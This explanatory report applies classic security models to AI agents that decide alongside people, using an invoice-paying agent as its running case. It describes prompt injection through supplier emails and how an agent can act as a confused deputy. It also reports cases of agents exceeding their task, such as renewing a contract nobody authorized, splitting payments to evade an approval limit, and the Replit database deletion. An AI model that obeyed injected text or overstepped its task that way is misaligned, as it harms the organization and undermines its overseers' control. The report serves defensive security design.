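# Security models for influence, authority and accountability when people and AI agents decide together

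## Who acts in a shared decision, and what a security model records

A security model is a simplified description of a system that states who may do what with which resources, what enforces those limits, and which dangers the limits should withstand. Engineers developed the classic models in the early 1970s for computers that many people shared, mainly to decide whether to grant a request, such as a user's request to read a file. Companies now also give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions with some freedom over how, using software tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. One person may set an agent's task, outside documents may shape its plan, and a second person may approve some of the results. Knowing that a request was permitted then doesn't tell us who or what influenced the outcome, or who is accountable for it.

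### The invoice agent

A clerk in a company's accounts department asks an AI agent to pay approved invoices of up to $5,000. A finance manager approves anything larger. The agent reads invoices, purchase records and emails from suppliers. It finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service, which invoice processing depends on, is about to lapse. Renewal costs $1,200 and the vendor is already on the list of permitted payees, so the agent could renew without asking anyone.

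The case adapts an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams; this report adds the clerk, the manager and the dollar amounts. OpenAI concludes that the renewal should fall outside the agent's task, even if the vendor and the amount are both permitted, because signing a contract has legal consequences. The guide also compares the agent with an employee, who would recognize a new commitment and ask someone, and with conventional software, which would stop because its rules do not cover renewals. The agent may infer that renewing helps with the invoices and try to pay, an error that comes from the same flexibility that makes it useful for messy invoices.

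### Permission, authority, influence, responsibility

Suppose the agent renews. It had permission, which is what the access rules let an actor do directly, but it lacked authority, which is the recognized right to decide something or to commit a person or organization to it. Someone can also have authority without permission. The finance manager, for example, may have the authority to sign software contracts but no login for the payment service. Security writing often treats the two as the same. *Conflux* (2026), a design for stopping agents from gaining privileges they should not have, defines authority as whatever the access-control system permits. By that definition, the renewal is authorized as long as the payment rule allows it.

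Influence is any effect that one actor's or source's input has on what another actor decides or does. If the vendor's reminder email prompted the renewal, the vendor influenced it, even though it had no access to the company's systems and no say over its contracts. The finance manager, who did have that say, had no influence because she never heard about the renewal. Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, treat influence as related to control but weaker. They describe control as influence strong enough to keep a situation the way the controlling party wants it. In their example, two people carry a table while a third watches and, without touching it, affects where it goes by calling out "turn around".

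Causal responsibility is how far an actor's own choice made a difference to the outcome. Researchers have proposed ways to measure it, which matter when people divide responsibility for an outcome. An input can influence a decision but have little causal responsibility for the outcome. If the reminder email led the agent to renew on Monday, but the agent would have found the expiry date in the contract file on Tuesday and renewed anyway, the email changed the renewal date but not whether the company is bound. Usually several choices matter at once. *Conflicts between Learning and Accountability in Patient Safety* (Woods, 2005) sums up research finding that accidents in complex systems have several contributors, each necessary but only jointly sufficient. Similarly, the renewal needed all of a loosely worded request from the clerk, a payment rule that allowed the sum and the payee without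 checking the purpose, and an inference by the agent.

Accountability is the duty to answer for an action, backed by evidence and consequences. The finance manager may have to explain the department's spending to the directors, although no choice of hers led to this item. The agent's choice mattered a great deal, but nobody can fine or dismiss the agent, and OpenAI leaves responsibility for the outcome with whoever deployed it. Woods describes accountability as a cycle in which people give accounts of their decisions, others judge those accounts and impose consequences, and the expectation of this shapes the next decision. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson (2004) uses the word more narrowly, to mean knowing who has had access to information or resources. A log can provide that knowledge, but an entry for a $1,200 payment does not settle who has to explain it.

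### The parts of a security model

In the standard access-control model, as Lampson describes it, a principal is a person, organization or program to which a system attributes a request. The principal asks to do something to an object, such as a file or a bank account. A guard between the two authenticates the request (who is asking?), checks the authorization (may this principal do this to this object?) and writes its decision to an audit log. In the invoice case, the guard is part of the payment service. The agent makes the request on the clerk's behalf, the object is the company's account, and the rule allows payments of up to $5,000 to listed payees.

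Engineers call the guard a reference monitor. The idea goes back to a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Designers of commercial systems had assumed that users might blunder but would not attack, so their controls contained accidents. The panel behind the study, reported by Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed instead a malicious user with a legitimate account and the ability to write programs. Against such a user, the monitor checks every attempt to reach data or another program against a table of allowed uses, the access matrix. It has to meet three requirements:

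- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for analysis and tests to cover completely.

These requirements are demanding, and Anderson showed how a real system failed them. The hardware of one Honeywell computer confined each program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But the machine suspended the check whenever the operating system's supervisor program worked on a user's behalf, so some accesses went unchecked. The supervisor did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, including supporting software, far too many for anyone to verify.

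The current US definition is broader than users and files. In the glossary of NIST, the national standards institute, the *general reference monitor concept* covers any mechanism that enforces a constraint. In principle, a monitor could therefore enforce "No new contract without the finance manager's consent", but it may lack the information to do so. A payment service receives a payee and an amount, so it can't distinguish $1,200 for a delivered invoice from $1,200 for another year of a subscription. OpenAI's remedy is to tie the agent's authority to the task and require independent approval for new commitments. That works only if some component can detect that a payment creates a new commitment.

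A model also needs stated assumptions about attackers and mistakes. Anderson would first define the threats, then design a system that demonstrably withstands them. He also listed the assumptions behind the reference monitor, including correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. Lampson leaves out human security, though he remarks that bribing an insider is very often the easiest way to break in. Leaving it out may be a tolerable simplification for a file server, but it is a large omission when people set the task and approve the result.

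Recent security models for agents differ in which parties they treat as possible attackers. *Kairos* (2026), a monitor at the boundary of an agent's environment, assumes an attacker who controls content the agent reads, such as web pages, files or messages. It trusts the person who issues the task and the operator who writes the policy. *Conflux* assumes that any principal may supply any input, but it leaves collusion between two authorized principals as a separate policy question. Of the two threat models, therefore, only that of *Conflux* covers a dishonest clerk.

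Nobody in the subscription case acted dishonestly. The vendor sent a true reminder, the clerk wanted the invoices paid, and the agent tried to keep the process running, so a list of attackers would not cover this case. The same guard could have stopped the renewal, but only if whoever wrote its rules had considered mistakes.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads in order to change what the agent does. For example, an attacker could send an email that appears to come from the signing service and tells any automated system to renew at once through a reseller on the payee list. If the agent complies, an outsider has directed the company's money without logging in to anything. *Kairos* describes such an agent as a confused deputy, an old term for a program tricked into using its own access on someone else's behalf. The agent serves the attacker while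 staying within its limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes this as untrusted content borrowing a person's authority. Strictly, the attacker borrows only the permission, since the right to commit the company stays where it was.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says prompt injection works because language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data (*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, December 2025). Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, or mark which text is data, but these methods add the distinction on top of the underlying technology. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, and programmers can prevent it by keeping commands and data apart. An NCSC official said prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in that way, according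 to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC's advice is to reduce the risk and the impact, and to consider not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

All of this has some precedent in older security thinking. Lampson's list of basic vulnerabilities includes careless or hostile parties who give bad instructions to "good but gullible programs", and he notes that the gullibility can cascade through several levels.

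One common response is to rank the sources of instructions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines a principal hierarchy, a strict order with the developer first, then the operator, the user, and finally the environment, which is everything the agent reads while it works. The survey finds that most implementations implicitly treat the environment as highly trusted, when it should be trusted least. The ranking helps when instructions conflict, but in the subscription case none do, because the clerk never said not to renew. The ranking also puts the clerk and the finance manager in the same class, "user", although the difference between their powers decides the case.

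*Conflux* instead treats prompt injection as one of several ways to gain influence over an action. Its defence checks whose input contributed to the action and what the access rules allow those contributors, so it does not have to recognize an injection. This seems the better starting point for the invoice agent, because both the forged email and the genuine reminder can inform the agent without being able to authorize a contract.

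### When responsibility outruns authority

Access control limits what actors can do. Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, adds a concern about what an organization can fairly and safely ask of them. Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed a rule for this in 2012, working mainly on cars that share the driving with a person. They distinguished four things. Ability is having the means to act well, including skill, time and tools. Authority is what the actor is allowed to do. Control is actually steering events. Responsibility is a duty assigned beforehand, for which others judge the actor afterwards, so it lies closer to accountability than to causal responsibility. The rule is an ordering:

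ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

It is unwise to give an agent more authority than it has the ability to use properly, and unfair to give it responsibility that exceeds its authority or ability. Whoever had more of the control should carry more of the responsibility. The extreme violation occurs when a machine does the entire task but a human keeps all the blame.

Designers sometimes break the ordering on purpose. In HAVEit, a European project on highly automated vehicles, the car could take over in an emergency that left the driver too little time to react. The driver could still override the car, because the liability rules and regulations of the time required it.

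In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) later added autonomy and accountability to the scheme. They argue that only people with enough ability, autonomy and authority to control a situation can be made accountable for it. They cite the "moral crumple zone" as the failure case, in which a person takes the blame for a machine they could not really control.

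The ordering is a qualitative design principle, and it does not catch every problem. The invoice agent satisfies it because the agent's ability to pay exceeds its authority, which the rule allows, and the agent bears no responsibility. But security engineers worry about that excess ability, and a payment limit is a crude way to reduce it. The ordering is more useful for the people around the agent. Suppose the company tells the clerk that she answers for everything the agent pays, but she can neither change its permissions nor see a payment before it goes out. She is then in what Woods calls an authority-responsibility double bind. Others will impose sanctions on her for outcomes, but she lacks the authority to influence what causes them.

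Woods illustrates the bind with a study by the consultant Larry Hirschhorn of a nuclear power plant after the Three Mile Island accident. Regulators had encouraged detailed written procedures, and the plant's managers demanded that staff follow them exactly. But the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other, so staff who followed them strictly sometimes could not do the job adequately. Waiting for formal permission to deviate slowed the work badly, and anyone who deviated without it was blamed if something went wrong. Licensed operators could be fined personally.

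Woods describes two responses. Some people push responsibility away, for instance by following a rule they know is wrong for the situation. More commonly, people build a covert work system, in which they do the job one way and document it another. Hirschhorn's evidence comes from a single plant, and a clerk with a payment agent is under far less pressure than a reactor operator. Still, the second response should worry anyone who relies on approvals and logs, because the documented work is then not the work people did.

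### Three questions about any action

A model of people and agents deciding together therefore has to record three things about any action: who could influence it, who authorized it, and who is accountable for it. OpenAI's guide has a similar list of four things an access request should establish: who or what is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what bounds, and how another system can verify and audit all this. The list omits influence, but the guide covers it separately in a question about which low-trust inputs can affect an agent's plan.

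The clerk, the vendor and anyone else whose text reached the agent could influence the $1,200 renewal. The access rules permitted the payment, but nobody authorized the contract. Who answers for the renewal inside the company depends on whether anyone assigned that responsibility before the agent started work.

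## Permissions, and what an actor can bring about through others

The company's access rules permitted the $1,200 renewal. Some other ways of writing them would have stopped it, but access rules describe only what each actor can do directly. To know what the agent could do to the company, or what a supplier could do by writing to the agent, the company also has to work out how actors can pass rights to each other and get others to act for them.

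### The access matrix

A reference monitor checks requests against an access matrix, and Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gave the matrix a general form. Each row stands for a domain, which is a context with its own set of powers, such as a user's session or a running program. Each column stands for an object that needs protection. The cell where they meet lists the domain's rights to the object. For the invoice case, part of the matrix might look like this:

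| | Supplier mailbox | Contract file | Payee list | Company account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | read | | read | pay up to $5,000* |
| Agent | read | read | read | pay up to $5,000 |
| Finance manager | | owner, read | owner, read, write | approve larger payments |
| Vendor | write | | | |

Lampson also gave rules for changing the matrix. The owner of an object can give any domain any right to it, which is how the finance manager let the agent read the contract file. The asterisk is a "copy flag", which lets the clerk copy her payment right to the agent and decide whether the copy also carries a flag. The agent's copy has no flag, so the agent can't pass the right to another agent. Lampson added the flag because, without it, nobody could stop an untested program from giving away its access.

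He also pointed out a gap in these rules. Whoever supervises a program cannot prevent an independent third party from cooperating with it, and his example was cheating on a test. In the table, the agent can read a contract file that the clerk can't, and the clerk had no say in that.

Apart from "owner", the entries mean nothing to the protection system itself, so the payment service has to interpret "pay up to $5,000".

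Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems store it in pieces. They can store each column with its object, as an access control list. The company account's list then has entries for the clerk, the agent and the finance manager. Or they can store each row with its domain, as a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and lets the holder use it in certain ways.

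*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities behave differently once a system is running, although many security people have treated them as equivalent ways to store the same information. The matrix doesn't show this difference because it records permissions at a single moment. With an access list, the agent refers to an account by its number, which anyone can write down, and the guard separately looks up whether the agent may use it. With a capability, the reference and the permission are the same thing, so an actor can't point to an object that it has no right to use.

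The two also differ in how finely they distinguish actors. An access list has to name its actors, which is hard if they come and go, so in practice the lists name user accounts. Capability systems can treat every running program as a separate actor. If the clerk starts three runs of the invoice agent, an access list would normally treat them all as "invoice agent", but with capabilities each run could hold only the permissions it needs to pay its own batch.

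### The same payment rule in three forms

Large organizations don't fill in the cells one at a time. They write general rules, usually in one of three styles, which Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reviews with AI agents in mind. The company's rule for small payments could take any of these forms:

- Role-based: the role "invoice payer" may pay up to $5,000 to listed payees. The clerk and the agent both have this role.
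- Attribute-based: allow a payment if the requester's department is "accounts", the amount is at most $5,000 and the payee's status is "listed".
- Relationship-based: allow a payment if the requester works for the accounts department, the department owns the account, and the payee is a supplier to the department. The amount is not a relationship, so the payment service checks the limit separately.

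The relationship-based style comes from Zanzibar, a Google system that stores a graph of who is related to what and decides requests by looking for the right kinds of links in it.

All three rules allow the renewal. A role describes the agent's position, which stays the same whatever the clerk asks the agent to do. The attribute rule could include a purpose, such as "invoice payment", but someone has to fill in the value. If the agent fills it in, the rule adds little, since this agent renewed the subscription because it took the renewal to be part of paying invoices.

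The relationship style can do better, because the company could require every payment to settle an invoice that matches a purchase order. This would block an unprompted renewal, which has neither. But if the clerk asked the agent to pay only the March invoices, it could still pay April's, because the link between a payment and an invoice doesn't depend on what the clerk requested. To limit the agent to the task, the company would have to record the task as an object and link the invoices to it.

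Tallam objects that these models assume human users, fairly static resources and one decision at a time. In his main example, two agents each retrieve a different dataset, and a third combines them for a user. Each retrieval may be permitted, but the combined data can reveal something the user has no right to know. Permissions can also change while the agents work, for example if the company removes a supplier from the payee list halfway through a run. Tallam stresses that these problems would remain even if nobody could trick an agent with prompt injection.

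*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the mismatch in terms of operating systems. Users authorize a task, such as summarizing some results, but the system gives the agent general tools for opening files, connecting to networks and starting programs. Each tool is harmless alone, but together they can do far more than the task needs. In the proposed system, an agent must submit a manifest before it starts, listing its inputs, outputs, tools and the points where a person must confirm. The system then builds only the operations on that list. The invoice agent might get an operation for paying a specific invoice, but no general connection to the payment service.

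This would have stopped the renewal if whoever wrote the manifest had been careful. The design assumes that manifests come from trusted managers, and a manifest that listed "make a payment" would still have allowed the renewal.

### Can an actor ever obtain a right?

The matrix shows who holds which rights now. Since actors can copy rights and grant them to others, the company may also want to know whether a series of permitted steps could give the agent a right it lacks, such as approving larger payments. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) called this the safety question and showed that no algorithm can answer it in every case.

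In their model, actors change the matrix through commands. A command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights, and if they do, it carries out a series of basic operations. These can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy an actor or object. A typical command is "If X owns file F, enter 'read' for Y on F." A command leaks a right if it enters the right in a cell that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands from that matrix leaks that right.

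Almost any useful system leaks in this sense, because owners are supposed to be able to share access. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing the trusted actors from the matrix before checking for leaks. In the invoice case, the company would remove the finance manager and check whether the remaining actors could obtain the approval right.

The proof shows that a protection system can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape:

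- Each cell of the tape becomes an actor, which owns the actor for the next cell. Ownership keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the actor holds over itself. The machine's current state is another such right, held by the actor for the cell that the machine is reading.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command, which checks the current state and symbol, replaces the symbol, and gives the new state to the neighbouring actor. If the machine moves past the part of the tape it has used so far, the command creates a new actor.

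The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it reaches its final state. An algorithm for the safety question would decide this, so no such algorithm exists.

The result rules out a single method that works for all systems, but a company can still prove that its own system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to programming languages, where no general test can determine whether a grammar is ambiguous, yet designers routinely prove that a particular grammar isn't. They also gave an algorithm for systems in which every command performs only one basic operation. That case is too restricted to be useful, since such a system can't create a file and record its owner in one step. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara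 and Li later corrected an error in the 1976 proof about how hard this restricted case is. The proof had wrongly assumed that commands which remove things make no difference.

Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* reports that Harrison and Ruzzo later showed the safety question stays undecidable even if nobody can delete or destroy anything, but becomes decidable if each command also tests only one condition. Banning the creation of new actors and objects makes it decidable too, although the worst cases may still take impractically long. An AI agent that can open accounts, set up shared folders or start further agents therefore makes its company's safety question harder to answer than it would be with a fixed list of actors and objects.

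### The confused deputy

An actor can also benefit from a right without any change to the matrix, if someone who holds the right uses it on the actor's behalf. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls "a nearly true story" of this happening at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive debugging output.
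2. Tymshare wanted statistics on how customers used the programming language, so the compiler also wrote to a file called STAT in SYSX. To make this possible, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the file with the billing records. A customer found out its name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
4. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to BILL. It could, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

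The customer had no right to write to BILL. The compiler had that right, but only so that it could keep statistics.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but some customers might have legitimate access there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare eventually let programs state whether they were using their own rights or the customer's. But some programs soon needed more than two sets of rights, and things other than files also needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

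He attributes the error to the compiler having permissions from two parties and no way to specify whose it was using for each file. Capabilities solve this particular problem. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would have to supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for BILL couldn't send the output there, even if they knew the file's name.

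An agent that reads email can end up in the compiler's position. The invoice agent has the right to make payments, and it takes payment details from suppliers who do not have that right. Suppose an email asks it to send one supplier's money to an account that belongs to another listed payee. If the payment service uses an access list, it checks whether the agent may pay that account, finds that it may, and sends the money.

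The company could attach to each purchase record a capability to pay only that record's supplier. The agent would use the capability from the record, and nothing written in an email could replace it. This works best if the agent holds only one such capability at a time. If it holds capabilities for two hundred suppliers, an email can still lead it to pick the wrong one.

That weakness is general. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* formally defines the problem for a small programming language. A program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, the attacker either cannot affect what ends up there or could have written the same value without help. The paper proves that capabilities prevent attacks like the one at Tymshare, in which the attacker tells the deputy where to write.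 But capabilities do not prevent attacks in which the deputy already holds the capability and the attacker affects how the deputy uses it.

In one of their examples, the deputy copies a value supplied by the attacker into a protected location, as a web server might pass hostile text to a database. In another, the attacker's input decides which of two values the deputy writes. The invoice agent is vulnerable to both attacks. A supplier can inflate the amount on an invoice, and an email saying that the signing service lapses tonight can affect whether the agent pays. In both cases, any payment goes to the right supplier through the right capability.

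Rajani and colleagues found conditions under which capabilities stop every attack of this kind. Roughly, the deputy must never start out with access to whatever the attacker wants to change. They concede that this would make their language useless for almost all practical purposes, and an invoice agent that couldn't pay would be just as useless. The company also wouldn't want to remove all outside influence, because the amount of an invoice is supposed to come from the supplier. Rajani and colleagues recommend using integrity labels to track where each value came from, and exempting the parts of a program that are designed to act on outside input.

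### Finding reach on a graph

Reach is everything an actor can bring about, directly or through others. In the early cases above, a person could work out an actor's reach by inspection, but in a company with hundreds of actors nobody could. The take-grant model is a way to calculate part of an actor's reach. Researchers developed the model in response to the undecidability result and made the problem manageable by fixing in advance the rules for changing rights.

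The take-grant model represents a system as a graph of actors and passive objects, in which arrows stand for rights. An actor with the "take" right over a target can acquire any right the target holds, and an actor with the "grant" right can give the target any right the actor holds. Actors can also create new objects or actors, with any rights over them, and give up their own rights. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) sets out these four rules and uses them to study which actors must cooperate for a right to be transferred.

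Here is a small graph for the invoice case, with a vault that stores login credentials and a portal where suppliers collect documents:

| Actor | Right | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | take | agent |
| Agent | take | credential vault |
| Agent | read | contract file |
| Agent | write | supplier portal |
| Finance manager | grant | credential vault |
| Finance manager | approve | large payments |
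| Vendor | read | supplier portal |

The clerk has no right to read the contract file. But she manages the agent's access, which the graph shows as a take right, so she can take "read" from the agent without the agent or anyone else having to act.

The clerk needs more steps to get the right to approve large payments. The finance manager grants that right to the vault, perhaps because she is going on holiday and wants her login to be available. The clerk takes the agent's take right over the vault, then uses it to take the approval right from the vault. This requires the manager and the clerk to act, but again not the agent.

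Snyder showed how to calculate this number for any graph. For each actor, he lists everything from which it can take rights and everything to which it can grant them, including through chains of take rights. The clerk's list contains the agent and the vault, and the finance manager's contains the vault. He then links two actors if one can grant a right to something on both lists and the other can take it from there. The number of actors in the shortest chain of links, from the one who wants the right to one who can supply it, is the smallest number who must act. In this graph the clerk and the manager are directly linked, so the answer is two.

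A company that wants two people involved in every large payment (separation of duties) could use this count to look for ways one person could make such a payment alone. It should repeat the count whenever the graph changes. For example, once the finance manager has left her approval right in the vault, the clerk can collect it alone, and the count drops to one.

Snyder separates sharing from theft. A right is stolen if the thief gets it without any original holder granting it to anyone. The clerk can steal read access to the contract file because she can take rights from the agent, but she can't steal the approval right because nobody has a take right over the finance manager. Snyder's definition allows the original holder to help in other ways, since someone could trick the holder into doing so.

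In this model, rights can pass in either direction along an arrow if the two actors cooperate. The agent can therefore acquire the clerk's payment right, even though her take right over the agent looks like one-way supervision. The agent first creates a new folder and keeps the take and grant rights over it. The clerk takes the grant right from the agent and uses it to put her payment right into the folder, and the agent then takes the payment right out. The agent needs the clerk to carry out two of these steps, but an agent that advises its supervisor all day may be well placed to suggest them.

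### Gaining information without a right to it

So far the graph has tracked rights. Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, observed that a user who can't get the right to read a file may still get its contents. They call it *de jure* acquisition if a user obtains the information by using a right of their own, and *de facto* acquisition if the user gets it some other way, usually with help. They added four rules for the second kind:

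- Post: one actor writes to a place that another actor reads, as with a mailbox.
- Pass: an actor reads from a source and writes what it finds somewhere else.
- Spy: one actor reads from a second actor, who reads from a source.
- Find: one actor writes to a second, who writes on to a third party.

In the graph, the vendor can learn what is in the contract file, even though the access matrix gives it no right to that file. The agent writes to the supplier portal and the vendor reads the portal, so by the post rule the vendor can receive what the agent knows. The agent reads the contract file, so by the spy rule the vendor can receive the file's contents too. Bishop and Snyder note that this isn't quite the same as having the right to read the file, because the copy may be incomplete and won't show later changes. Such a copy would probably still be enough for a vendor who wants to know what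 its competitors charge.

The post rule also applies in the other direction. The vendor writes to the supplier mailbox and the agent reads it, so the vendor's text reaches the agent. A prompt injection would take the same path as an honest renewal reminder.

Algorithms can answer both kinds of question in time proportional to the size of the graph. That is a large improvement on the general safety question, but the model leaves out a lot to achieve it. Its basic tests for sharing and information flow assume that everyone will cooperate, so they show what is possible, not what is likely. The model also cannot limit how many times a right is used, so an actor with the right to make one payment has the right to make a thousand. It shows that the vendor's text reaches the agent but cannot represent what the agent does after reading it.

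### How behaviour changes reach

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), address this last omission by separating permission from what an actor can cause through others whose behaviour it can shape. They call the second "authority", but this report calls it "reach" and treats it as separate from the recognized right to decide. In their view, earlier analysis considered only the arrangement of the access graph, and on that basis researchers claimed to have proven that capability systems could not enforce some basic policies, such as revoking access after granting it.

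Miller, Yee and Shapiro show how a capability system can support revocable access. Alice wants to give Bob access to Carol but be able to end it later. She creates an intermediary that forwards messages to Carol, and gives Bob access only to the intermediary. When she tells it to stop forwarding, Bob still holds his capability but can no longer use it to reach Carol. Someone who looked only at the graph of capabilities might conclude that Bob could always reach Carol, because the graph doesn't show how the intermediary behaves.

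The company could put a similar intermediary between the agent and the payment service. It would forward only payments that matched a purchase order, and would stop when the clerk told it to. The agent's reach would then be smaller than the arrows suggest.

An agent's behaviour can also extend another actor's reach. The vendor only has permission to send email and read the portal, and its reach is not much greater than that if the agent ignores instructions in email. But if the agent follows them, the vendor can, with the same permissions, bring about almost anything the agent can, including payments from the company's account.

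The company can check a twenty-line intermediary by reading its code, but it can't check a language model that way. It can test how often its agent follows hostile instructions, but the results may change when the model's supplier releases a new version. The cautious assumption is that anyone who can write to the agent might get it to do anything its permissions allow. This will usually overestimate the danger, but the company can calculate that estimate.

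### How much can happen before someone else decides?

OpenAI's guide starts from a similar assumption and offers three measures for comparing agents. The "reachable surface" is all the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. The "effective blast radius" is the harm that remains possible with security controls in place. The "maximum completed effect" is the most serious thing the agent can finish before someone or something else has to make a decision.

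The invoice agent's reachable surface includes the mailbox, the contract file, the payee list, the credential vault, the supplier portal and the payment service. A list like this is easy to make and somewhat alarming, but it doesn't account for any limits.

The payee list prevents payments to strangers, and the $5,000 limit prevents large single payments. The effective blast radius still includes paying the wrong listed supplier, paying the same invoice twice, and posting confidential prices on the portal. OpenAI warns that combining access to sensitive data with a way to send things out creates a route for disclosure. Applying the post and spy rules to the graph revealed the same route. The company could close it by removing either the agent's access to the contract file or its right to write to the portal.

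The finance manager has to approve any payment over $5,000, but this rule limits each payment, not the total, so the maximum completed effect is more than $5,000. An agent could make a hundred payments of $4,900, spending $490,000 without anyone else's approval. It could also split a $12,000 invoice into three payments of $4,000, and might do so without meaning to evade the rule if a large payment failed and it looked for another way to finish the job. A daily limit of $20,000 would reduce the financial part of the maximum completed effect to $20,000 a day.

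A company that requires approval for payments has dealt with only one of the effects its invoice agent can complete. The $1,200 renewal is well below any sensible spending limit, but it commits the company to a year-long contract. Approval can also fail to prevent disclosure. In an example from OpenAI, an agent reads customers' cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The approval controls whether the reply goes out, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records, and it may have another permitted way to disclose them.

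In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database, the live data behind a working service. The incident shows what happens if nobody limits the completed effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes the deletion to an over-broad configuration of the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment in which it ran. The configuration gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. As with the renewal, the agent had permission to do something that its task did not call for. A development task rarely needs write access to live data, so a narrower configuration could have prevented the deletion however the agent behaved.

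Narrow permissions are hard to maintain, however. Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent products and found that 16 let users set boundaries, such as which directories or services an agent may use. These boundaries tend to widen with use. A user who is tired of interruptions clicks "always allow", or approves something for a whole session, and the permission remains after it is no longer needed. OpenAI recommends permissions that expire rather than permanent extensions. As of April 2026, Wang and colleagues had found no product with a principled way to narrow the boundaries as well as widen them.

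## Passing authority from people to agents and between agents

The clerk had no authority to sign software contracts, so she could not give the agent any. She did pass on her permission to make small payments, and that was enough for the renewal. Delegation means giving another actor the right to use some of one's own authority. A system that supports delegation must record who delegated what to whom, so that whoever receives a request can decide whether to act on it.

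### Speaking for another actor

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, developed a logic for this at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. They wanted a file server to judge requests that had passed through several machines and programs on their way from a user. In the logic, principals make statements, and a request is one kind of statement. "Says" is a technical term: a principal says something if the system can proceed as though the principal had uttered it. The logic combines principals in a few ways:

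| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A speaks for B | If A says something, we can believe that B says it too. |
| A and B | This pair says something only if both of them say it. |
| A quoting B | A says that B says something. A could be mistaken or lying. |
| A as R | A acts in role R, which limits A's authority. |
| A for B | A acts on behalf of B, and both have agreed to this. |

"Speaks for" also connects people to computers. The clerk can't put a statement directly into a bank's computer, so she needs a channel that speaks for her, such as a cryptographic key that only she can sign with. The agent needs its own key for the same reason.

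Any principal can let another speak for it by saying so, which Lampson and colleagues call a handoff. They see little danger in this rule because the second principal could usually get the same result by asking the first to make each statement itself.

### Should the bank pay?

Suppose the agent sends the company's bank a signed message: "The clerk says: pay $1,200 to the signing service." So far this is only the agent quoting the clerk, and the bank has no reason to believe the quotation. It can accept the message as coming from "the agent for the clerk" if the two of them have set up a delegation:

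1. The clerk signs a statement that the agent, when it quotes her, speaks for "the agent for the clerk".
2. The agent accepts by signing the same statement, quoting the clerk.
3. The clerk and the agent quoting her have now both made this statement. By an axiom of the logic, whatever those two say together, "the agent for the clerk" says.
4. "The agent for the clerk" has therefore said who may speak for it. By the handoff rule, the bank can believe this.
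5. The agent now quotes the clerk as saying "pay", so "the agent for the clerk" says "pay".
6. The bank looks for "the agent for the clerk" on the account's access list.

The logic establishes who is asking, and the access list determines whether the bank should pay. If the list contains only the clerk, the bank should refuse, because "the agent for the clerk" is a weaker principal than the clerk and does not speak for her. If the list allows the agent to pay up to $5,000 on her behalf, the bank should pay.

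The agent has to accept the delegation in step 2 because it is adding its own authority to the clerk's. Lampson and colleagues did not want a program to do that by accident, which is roughly how a confused deputy comes to misuse its authority.

The clerk agreed to the delegation but not to this payment, so when the agent quotes her as asking for the renewal, the quotation is false. The bank still accepts it as her request. She could reduce the risk by delegating only as "the clerk as invoice payer", so that the bank could give this role fewer rights than she has herself. But a role only works if the actor behaves appropriately in it. For a program, Lampson and colleagues equate the role with a specification that the program obeys, and they identify the program by a digest, a short fingerprint computed from its code. The bank could use a digest to check which version of the agent is running,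 but this would give much less assurance than it would for an accounting program, because no specification determines what a language model does after reading an email.

### What the bank loses through impersonation

The clerk could instead sign a simpler statement that the agent speaks for her. The bank would then conclude "the clerk says pay", just as it would if she had made the payment herself. An access list written in terms of principals could not give the agent a lower payment limit than hers, and a record of the conclusion would not show which of them had paid.

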